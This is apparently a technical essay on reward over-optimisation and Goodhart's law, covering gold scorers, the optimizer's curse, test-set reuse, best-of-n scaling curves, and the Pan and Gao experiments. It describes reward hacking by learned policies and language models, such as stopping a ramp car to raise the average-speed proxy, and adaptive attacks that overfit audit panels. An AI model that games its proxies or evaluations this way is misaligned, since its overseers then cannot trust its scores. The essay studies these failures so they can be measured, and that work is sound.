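A proxy score can keep rising after it stops tracking the target, so it can't reveal the divergence by itself. In the drawer task, the examiner can check in the simulator how far the drawer has moved. Most controllers have no such readout, so the examiner needs another measure of the target. That measure helps only if its errors differ from the proxy's, because a controller that exploits an error in the proxy will score well on any measure with the same error.

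### Five routes to the target

A simulator is usually the most convenient place to measure the target. Building one and defining success may take months, but each run then needs only computing time, so an examiner can measure thousands of runs at every level of optimization pressure. The examiner can also restart from a saved state and try the plans that the controller rejected. But a person still has to write the "true" reward, and if it requires only that the drawer move 15 centimetres, an arm that rips the drawer off its rails will pass. A controller may also succeed by exploiting a fault in the simulated physics, in which case its score does little to predict how it would perform on a real arm.

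When no program can compute the target, as with the quality of a summary, researchers often use a *gold scorer*, a fixed and usually larger model that stands in for the target and labels the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models this way. Training a gold scorer takes many human labels, but it can then score any number of outputs. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the two models' judgements have diverged, though people might not agree that quality fell. A more dangerous error is for the gold score to keep rising while quality falls, which happens when both models overrate the same strange behaviour. This is likely if they learned from similar data.

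Training the second model on separate data does not remove this risk, because models that share a wrong assumption can still make similar errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research that uses one model to choose a policy and a model to estimate how much the policy would help. In 21% of the papers, the researchers set data aside to test their prediction model, yet reported the training model's estimate for the policy they had optimised. In another 8%, they trained a separate evaluation model on the set-aside data, which is close to using a gold scorer. Even this could produce estimated gains that did not exist, including with data from a randomised trial, unless the models had the right form and no regularisation (a penalty that pulls a model towards simpler answers).

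In blind human judgement, people compare the behaviour of two controllers without knowing which is which. This is expensive, and a precise estimate takes many comparisons. With 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% is hard to distinguish from no preference. But judges can notice failures that nobody thought to write into a metric. Blinding stops them from favouring the controller they expect to win, though they may still repeat the labellers' mistakes. If the arm's hand hides the drawer from the camera, a new judge watching the same footage will be misled as easily as the labeller was. An examiner should therefore give judges something the labellers lacked, such as a second camera angle or, for a coding agent, the chance to run the program.

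Sometimes the real outcome is known only later, such as whether a repair holds or a patient recovers. Such outcomes are often the closest thing to the target, and a controller that has learned only to score well will have trouble producing good ones. But the examiner must wait, and a bad controller can harm other people in the meantime. Other changes during the wait can also affect the result, which is one reason developers keep some traffic on the old controller for comparison. To avoid the delay, people are tempted to use an early sign of the outcome, as someone might use wedding ring sales to predict births, but that sign is another proxy.

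A reserved test set consists of tasks that nobody used to train the controller or to choose between versions of it. Developers can set aside a share of the tasks they already have, then use them to check whether a gain carries over to new tasks of the same kind. This does not check the proxy itself, although people easily assume it does. If the same learned scorer marks both sets of tasks, the controller can exploit the same flaw in both. New tasks protect against luck and memorisation, but only a different measure will reveal a flaw in the original one. Accuracy on reserved labels also has limits, and it gave no warning in the drawer case.

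### The best of several looks better than it is

Even an unbiased measure of the target misleads a developer who uses it to pick a winner. Suppose a developer has ten equally good controllers and measures each once, with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single score is biased, but the highest score belongs to the controller with the luckiest error. The chance that all ten errors fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one does. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the largest of the ten errors averages

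$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

The highest-scoring of ten equally good controllers looks, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. If each controller has a 50% chance of opening the drawer on any attempt and gets 20 test runs, the winner will open it in 67% of its runs on average. If the winner then gets 20 more runs, its expected score on those runs is 50%.

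This is the *optimizer's curse*, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to about 2 for thirty, according to figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). Real differences between the options weaken it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options with different gaps between their true values. When the gap is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. At a gap of three, they are 0.07 and 98%. Because of a simulation mistake, the 2006 paper had put the disappointment at a gap of one at only 0.22, so the curse fades more slowly as the gap widens than that paper reported.

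The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh tasks and report only the second result. Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate of how much the options really differ. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, this multiplies each option's lead over the average by the same fraction as in regressional failure.

Several readers of Muehlhauser's essay were unsatisfied because it's unclear where the prior should come from and the correction usually doesn't change which option ranks first. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. One reader imagined ten boxes of coins, one with an exact label of 50 and nine with very unreliable labels, the highest of which was 60. All nine actually held 45 coins. A controller's excellent score from ten runs deserves similar suspicion when compared with another's good score from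 five hundred.

A developer who tests only one change at a time, and keeps it if the score goes up, can also overestimate gains. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) consider a change that lowers true performance by one standard error of the test. The developer keeps this change only when noise raises the score by more than one standard error. In those cases, the measured gain exceeds the true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the developer records an average gain of about half a standard error for a harmful change.

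Selection luck can also distort comparisons between versions. A version with a lucky score will tend to look worse after its next edit, even if the edit did nothing. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested whether better versions of a self-editing coding agent made better edits. To avoid this distortion, it measured each version's quality on one half of the tasks and the effect of the edit on the other half. It found no sign that better versions made better edits.

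### A self-modifying agent on fresh tasks

Wang (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, looked for a gap between proxy and target in an agent that rewrote its own skills. The agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products, using a library of small skills with four settings each, such as a price ceiling. In each round, a language model proposed edits, and a gate accepted the edited library only if its mean reward over 20 held-out episodes beat the current library's. Wang ran this loop six times, for ten rounds each, with two random seeds at each of three library sizes. The accepted changes gained 0.0064 on the gate's tasks, where rewards run from 0 to 1, but the final libraries lost 0.0486 on 60 fresh tasks.

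Noise could produce opposite signs at these magnitudes, though Wang argues otherwise and treats the result as an early sign of Goodhart's law. The gate accepts only changes that score higher, so accepting any change guarantees a gain on its tasks. If the changes did nothing, the result on fresh tasks would still be negative about half the time.

Wang gives no standard errors for either figure. Mean rewards in these runs were around 0.2, so the reward on one task can have a standard deviation of at most 0.4, and the mean over 60 tasks can have a standard error of at most about 0.05. In a later set of six runs, the standard deviation of the final gate scores across the two seeds at each library size ranged from 0.025 to 0.044. A loss of 0.0486 averaged over six runs may be more than noise, but if all six used the same 60 tasks, their errors would not average out.

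The two figures also seem to be on different scales. Wang lists gate gains for six runs of this design, which add up to 0.382, and dividing by the 60 rounds gives 0.0064. If the reported gain was calculated this way, it is a gain per round, and the gain per run is ten times larger, while the loss covers a whole run. Those runs appear to predate a correction to the gate, which had compared candidates' held-out scores with the starting library's score on training tasks. The probe therefore supports only the conclusion that the gate's gain was not evidence that the agent had improved. It remains uncertain whether the agent got worse.

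Hu and Tang's experiment is larger, and they fixed its hypotheses beforehand. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' requests and solving school maths problems, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a selection set. Hu and Tang ran each combination of model, task and set size eight times. With 16 items in the selection set, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On bank requests with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed. Larger selection sets also led to larger gains in held-out accuracy in classifying questions, but not in maths.

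Checking such a loop takes relatively few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's nominal budget with 16 items, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

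### How a reserved test set wears out

A reserved test set loses some of its value each time someone acts on its results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and received a validation error for each method it tried. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

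Statistics puts a limit on this kind of damage. Suppose the score is the share of $n$ tasks that a controller passes, and that $N$ different controllers could end up taking the test. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of their scores lies within

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true pass rate. If the developer builds 20 controllers beforehand, $N$ is 20. If each new controller depends on earlier results, $N$ must include every controller that any sequence of results could have led to. For 1,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, and a developer who follows a fixed rule in choosing what to try next, the margins are:

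| Use of the test set | $N$ | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, tested once | 1 | 4.3 |
| 20 controllers, all built beforehand | 20 | 5.8 |
| 20 in sequence, each result only "accept" or "reject" | about $10^6$ | 9.4 |
| 20 in sequence, each result an exact score | about $10^{57}$ | 26 |

Ordinary errors are much smaller than these worst-case guarantees, but the guarantees explain why protective schemes restrict what a test reveals. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, releases a new score only when it significantly improves on the best so far. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a scheme for self-improving agents that reveals only whether a change passed, and divides its permitted chance of error among all possible histories of these pass-or-fail decisions.

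*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) proves a related guarantee for a model that earns reward by improving its predictions. The reward at each step is the fall in the model's loss on an audit panel, a fixed set of examples that it never trains on and cannot alter. If the loss rises, the reward is negative. Writing $E_t$ for the panel loss after step $t$, the total reward over $T$ steps is

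$$(E_0 - E_1) + (E_1 - E_2) + \dots + (E_{T-1} - E_T) = E_0 - E_T$$

In the total reward, all the losses between the first and the last cancel. If the panel loss is within $\Delta$ of the true loss at both of those points, the total reward exceeds the real improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however long training lasts. Here $\Delta$ is the margin from the formula above multiplied by the range of the loss.

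The paper then breaks its assumptions one at a time, using synthetic grid puzzles. When the reward counted gains but ignored losses, a model could earn it repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the same thing. The total reached 1.42, but counting losses as well made it slightly negative. Training directly on a panel of 24 examples produced an apparent gain of 2.39 and a real loss of 1.50.

In another test, an attacker couldn't see the panel but received an exact audit score for each of 8,000 attempts. With a panel of 200 examples, apparent improvement exceeded real improvement by 3.24, about twice the $2\Delta$ threshold of 1.64, in all 20 repetitions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the threshold matches the formula for 8,000 models chosen beforehand, whereas the attacker used earlier scores to choose each model and so could have reached far more. Scoring each attempt on a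 fresh subsample reduced the excess to 1.37. Using the Ladder, rounding the scores and releasing the result only once each reduced it to zero. The attack always worked on panels of up to 800 examples and never on panels of 3,200 or more.

Sealing an audit keeps its score accurate, but the score may still measure the wrong thing, and the paper warns that its guarantee does not cover everything a deployer cares about. Benchmarks with several criteria are also harder to protect. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested attacks on four language-model benchmarks. On one, Open LLM, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in at least 61% of 250 trials. The paper concludes that responding mainly to clear improvements on the previous best, the idea behind the Ladder, offers less protection than previously thought.

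Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than deliberate attacks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes work in which researchers built new versions of old test sets. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. One explanation is that most successful methods have short descriptions. If an informed colleague who has never seen the test results can build a controller from a few sentences, those sentences can't contain much information about the test's peculiarities. Reuse is more worrying when an automated search gets exact scores from a small test set, as the coding agent's 34 attempts showed.

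### Training on a measure or holding it back

A developer who holds back a measure for testing gives up using it to train the controller, where it could have helped. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) argues for holding it back. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a good controller, and that a test passes 90% of good controllers and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 runs, nine good controllers and nine bad ones pass. A developer who retrains from scratch until a controller passes therefore ends up with a good one half the time, after five or six runs on average.

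Now suppose the developer adds the test to the training objective, and a bad controller needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change. Almost every controller then passes, so the chance that a passing controller is good is still about 10%. MacDermott compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase and soon finds a French speaker. The other puts the phrase on a poster beforehand, so anyone can look up the translation and collect the money.

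The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule only if earlier test results do not influence later runs. MacDermott concedes that real developers use those results to decide what to try next and can overfit to them, though in practice this causes far less trouble than training on the test. The benefit also shrinks when good controllers are rare and the tests are weak. If 1% of controllers are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a controller that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

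One reply to the essay objects that training on a test can also make more controllers good. The odds that a controller is good after passing are

$$\text{odds before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}$$

If the developer holds the test back, the odds that a passing controller is good are $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 9 = 1$, or a 50% chance. If training on the test raised the share of good controllers from 10% to 60% and made every controller pass, the test would no longer distinguish good from bad. The developer would still have a 60% chance of getting a good controller, and would need only one run. MacDermott's argument is most convincing when passing the test is much easier than doing the job, and the objection is stronger when doing the job is the easiest way to pass.

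To find out whether training on a measure helps, a developer can train one trial controller on it and judge that controller by a second measure with different weaknesses. If the second measure improves too, training on the first has probably helped. If only the first improves, the developer should go back to using it as a test. The trial works only if the second measure has not been used in training, so a developer with several measures of the target should reserve at least one for testing.

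## Raising optimisation pressure in steps

An examiner has to take the reserved measure of the target at several levels of optimisation pressure to find the target's peak, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. With a single measurement of one controller, the examiner can't tell whether more optimisation would raise the target or whether optimisation has already begun to lower it. Adding a measurement from the start of training isn't enough, because the target may have risen and fallen in between.

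### Choosing a scale

Training steps are usually the easiest scale to use, because a developer can save copies of the controller during a single run and measure them afterwards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a rubric (a list of things a good answer should contain) as the proxy. On a separate, harder medical benchmark, the model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

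The number of training steps alone doesn't show how much the controller has changed, because that depends on the size of each update too. Goodhart effects can also appear at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe, so one run doesn't show when they will appear in another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when detectable reward hacking would become dominant in coding models. The step varied so much between recipes, and between repeated runs, that they forecast a distribution of steps instead of a single one.

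Increasing model size is another common way to raise optimisation pressure. A larger policy network can represent strategies that a smaller one can't, including some that exploit the proxy. But each size needs its own training run, so differences between sizes partly reflect random variation between runs. A larger network may also be better at the intended task.

An examiner can raise optimisation pressure by letting the controller act more precisely or observe more accurately. If all the old actions remain available, the best achievable target value cannot fall. A drop in the target must then come from what the proxy rewards or from worse training. A rise is harder to interpret, because finer control also helps a controller that does not exploit the proxy.

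For a controller that searches, the examiner can change the number of options it samples, or a setting such as the drawer planner's temperature, without retraining. Sample counts can span several orders of magnitude, but a thousand samples from a controller that nearly always does the same thing apply less pressure than a thousand from a varied one. KL divergence from the reference controller accounts for this difference and measures search and training on the same scale. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the proxy, and two methods can achieve the same gain at very different KL divergences.

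### Nine proxies in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic sweep of this kind on four tasks. In a traffic simulator, a learned policy set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulator based on Austin, Texas, the policy could tighten, relax or maintain social-distancing rules. The other two tasks were flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

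Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different quantity, and one measured the goal on only part of the road. They trained policies of many sizes on each proxy and scored them all on the true reward. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Target fell with size | Fell abruptly |
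|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
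| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of expected cost | Yes | No |

The target fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a particular model size. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions.

The clearest case is a highway merge, where the policy drives a car that has to join the highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy rewards a high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Small policies merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed, because cars on the highway greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

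Average speed and average commute time can both rise, as in an invented example where 20 cars each have 1.8 kilometres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 20 drive at 18 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 90 seconds. The average speed rises from 18 to 19 metres per second, but the average commute is longer if the stopped car takes more than 290 seconds to arrive.

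The small policies merged and did not block the ramp even slightly, so an examiner who had tested only them could not have extended the trend to predict that larger policies would block it.

In the COVID task, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The proxy left out the political cost of imposing strict rules while few people were visibly ill. The insulin case is more debatable. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A patient who doesn't pay for insulin might not consider that a failure.

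Pan and colleagues also varied the other scales, though on fewer tasks. When they let the self-driving cars choose acceleration in finer increments, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant. More COVID testing, which gave the policy a better view of infections, tended to lower the true reward slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy. In Riverraid, larger models trained on the proxy that underweights smooth movement did not earn less true reward, so the proxy appears harmless in the table. But when Pan and colleagues trained a policy on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell, which shows that varying only one scale can miss a proxy's failure on another.

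Most of these proxies looked acceptable by the usual check, which is correlation with the true reward. Over 30 runs of a policy, the correlation was usually strong and positive, even in tasks where the target fell. Among the environments tested this way, it was negative only in the merge task with the speed proxy. It was also lower for trained policies than for policies at the start of training, as the covariance rule would predict when a controller moves towards the proxy's errors.

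### Trying to spot a bad policy from its actions

Since the true reward is often unavailable, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without it. Their detectors compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, which is small to medium in size and whose performance people have checked. While the unknown policy runs, the detectors compare, at regular intervals, the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. A larger difference makes the unknown policy more suspicious.

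The detectors were tested on five tasks, each with 10 to 23 policies that one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector for each task scored between 71% and 89%, but none was reliable on all five. One that scored 88% on the COVID task scored only 57% on a traffic task, and another scored 45% on the COVID task.

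These percentages are rough because they come from so few policies. The method also has the same problem as KL divergence, since a policy may act differently from the trusted one because it is better. An examiner who doesn't know the true reward can't know in advance which detector will suit the task.

### Do larger policies exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to increase with model size. Later results are mixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, but the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with a weak verifier, a model that decides which of a rubric's criteria an answer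 meets. Early in training, a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected about 39% of the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. That share then rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied policy size and training steps together. They trained the policies to write stories using the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge, while a fixed gold scorer rated the stories separately. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, near step 320 for the 4-billion policy, and at about step 460, near the end of the record, for two smaller policies. The largest policy reached the highest peak but declined earliest. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout.

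Larger policies may learn both the task and the exploit faster, so comparing sizes at one fixed training step can favour either the larger or the smaller policy. Varying model size is reasonable only if the examiner also measures each size at several points in training.

### Counting samples

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to raise optimisation pressure in exact amounts. The reference controller produces $n$ answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing $n$ raises the pressure, and setting $n = 1$ gives the reference controller unchanged.

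The KL divergence follows from ranking every possible answer by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank $u$ of one random answer is uniform. For the best of $n$, the density is $nu^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ answers may be the winner and the other $n-1$ must rank below it. The divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

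For large $n$ this is close to $\ln n - 1$, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though researchers often treat it as exact. Suppose a controller chooses between two equally likely actions, one of which scores higher. Even if it always takes the better action, its divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69. More samples cannot raise the divergence above that limit, but the formula gives 4 at 147 samples.

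The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the same answer rarely appears twice. Long texts usually meet this condition at moderate $n$. A traffic light with only four settings fails it, so plotting its results against the formula would greatly overstate the optimisation pressure.

### The gold-scorer curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured whole curves of gold score against optimisation pressure for language models, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Their 6-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold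 score as optimisation proceeded.

They found that the curves became simple when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gold score rises under light pressure, and $\beta$ determines how soon it stops rising.

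The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at the maximum.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. Solving $\ln n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives about 147 samples.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
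|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The top of the curve is very flat. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 barely changes the gain, and the controller would fall back to where it started only at about 24 million samples.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its own peak distance. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very light pressure, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these fitted or extrapolated worse.

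Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples and found that the formula predicted the gold scores well. They had no similar test of the reinforcement-learning formula on data collected after they chose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so it took more optimisation pressure to make the gold score fall. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the optimised model mattered little in the one comparison made, between models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less because it started better, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

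Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. A divergence of 10 may therefore be heavy pressure for best-of-n but light pressure for reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, with reinforcement learning reaching the higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they suspected this result depended on their training settings.

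The falling gold scores also rule out independent, light-tailed error as the whole explanation. In Gao and colleagues' account, regressional failure causes the part of the shortfall proportional to $d$, and extremal failure causes most of the decline. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

All these results concern agreement between two models. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples the system answered "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it answered with a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 it gave a rambling answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Because the gold score on a single prompt can fall and then rise again like this, an examiner must average over many prompts.

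The general pattern has held across different methods. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), quality under ordinary best-of-n sampling still rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate scorer. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

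### How much the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference controller that the developer allows.

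They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the answers relevant. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the values or the prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then beat the reference controller by more than

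$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The budget term would apply even if every value were known exactly, because a policy that must stay close to the reference controller can't choose rare, excellent answers often enough. The data term comes from counting the relevant answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

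Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. The data term is then 7.6, which limits the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 7.6 does not raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound's rate of growth can be reached, by constructing a set of comparisons and a proxy with which the optimised policy achieves it.

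The formula levels off but never falls, because it assumes that each answer's proxy score is its expected true value given the comparisons. The mean proxy score and the mean true value therefore agree under any policy, and more pressure brings smaller gains but no harm. Real learned scorers summarise their data less accurately, so the true value can decline. The formula therefore estimates when extra pressure stops helping, but it does not estimate how quickly the true value falls afterwards.

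To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they ran best-of-$n$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

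For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$, so returns to more labels clearly diminish fast. The need for the square root is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ goes from 2.5 to 3.6. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, all the fits became somewhat worse, and $\log M$ fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

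The experiment does not test the whole formula either. With 8,192 samples, the KL divergence is about 8. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, the budget would become the limit at roughly 3,000 comparisons, and further labels would help little. But the peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. A small $p$ could explain this, but nobody measured $p$. Aouad and colleagues also added comparisons by adding prompts, so the results may partly reflect a greater variety of prompts. Collecting more labels on the same prompts could produce a different curve.

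The law fitted even though it assumes normally distributed gold scores, and the scores on the four prompts examined were not normally distributed. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted the sampled answers, without human labels or policy training. The law is a reasonable first guess about the value of additional labels for a trained robot policy with human raters, but it has not been tested in that setting.

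### When a decline will show

A sweep has to go far enough past the peak for the decline to be detectable. In the table of samples above, going from 147 samples to 1,000 lowers the gain by only 0.05. Suppose scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1, and the examiner uses different prompts at each level. Separating those two levels by two standard errors would take about 3,700 prompts at each, while separating 147 samples from 60,000 would take about 70. Reusing the same prompts at both levels would usually reduce these numbers, but extending the range often takes less effort than measuring more precisely near the peak. The smaller policies of Raychev and colleagues peaked near the end of the record, so those runs don't show whether a serious decline would have followed.

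The steps must also be fine enough to show how the target changes. A sweep that jumps from a small policy to one a hundred times larger may show that the target fell, but not whether it fell gradually or dropped at one size. Coarse steps can also miss the rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that learn directly from preferences can start to decline before one full pass through the training data. A developer who saves a copy only after each full pass would see a controller that gets worse from the first copy onwards, and might blame the method instead of the amount of training.

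The sweep can't show the proxy and the target diverging if the proxy has no room to rise. The coding agents in *SpecBench* (2026) passed nearly all the visible tests, whether the underlying model was weak or strong, and only hidden tests separated them. Pushing such an agent harder on the visible tests would hardly change its score. The target may still fall, as it did when Pan and colleagues gave the cars finer control, but this is not over-optimisation as defined here if the proxy stays flat. The examiner should look for a harder version of the proxy or start from a weaker reference controller.

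Finally, the examiner needs to measure the target at every level, because the proxy doesn't show which levels to check. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the target every 25 training steps. With the weak verifier, the model's score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score the verifier gave was highest at or very near the last checkpoint in every run.

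Measuring only the final checkpoints can even reverse a comparison. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a policy that learned from a specially trained reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy that learned from the same judge without the special training was at 542 at that step. Comparing only the final checkpoints would have favoured the judge without special training, although stopping earlier with the specially trained judge would have given a much better policy.

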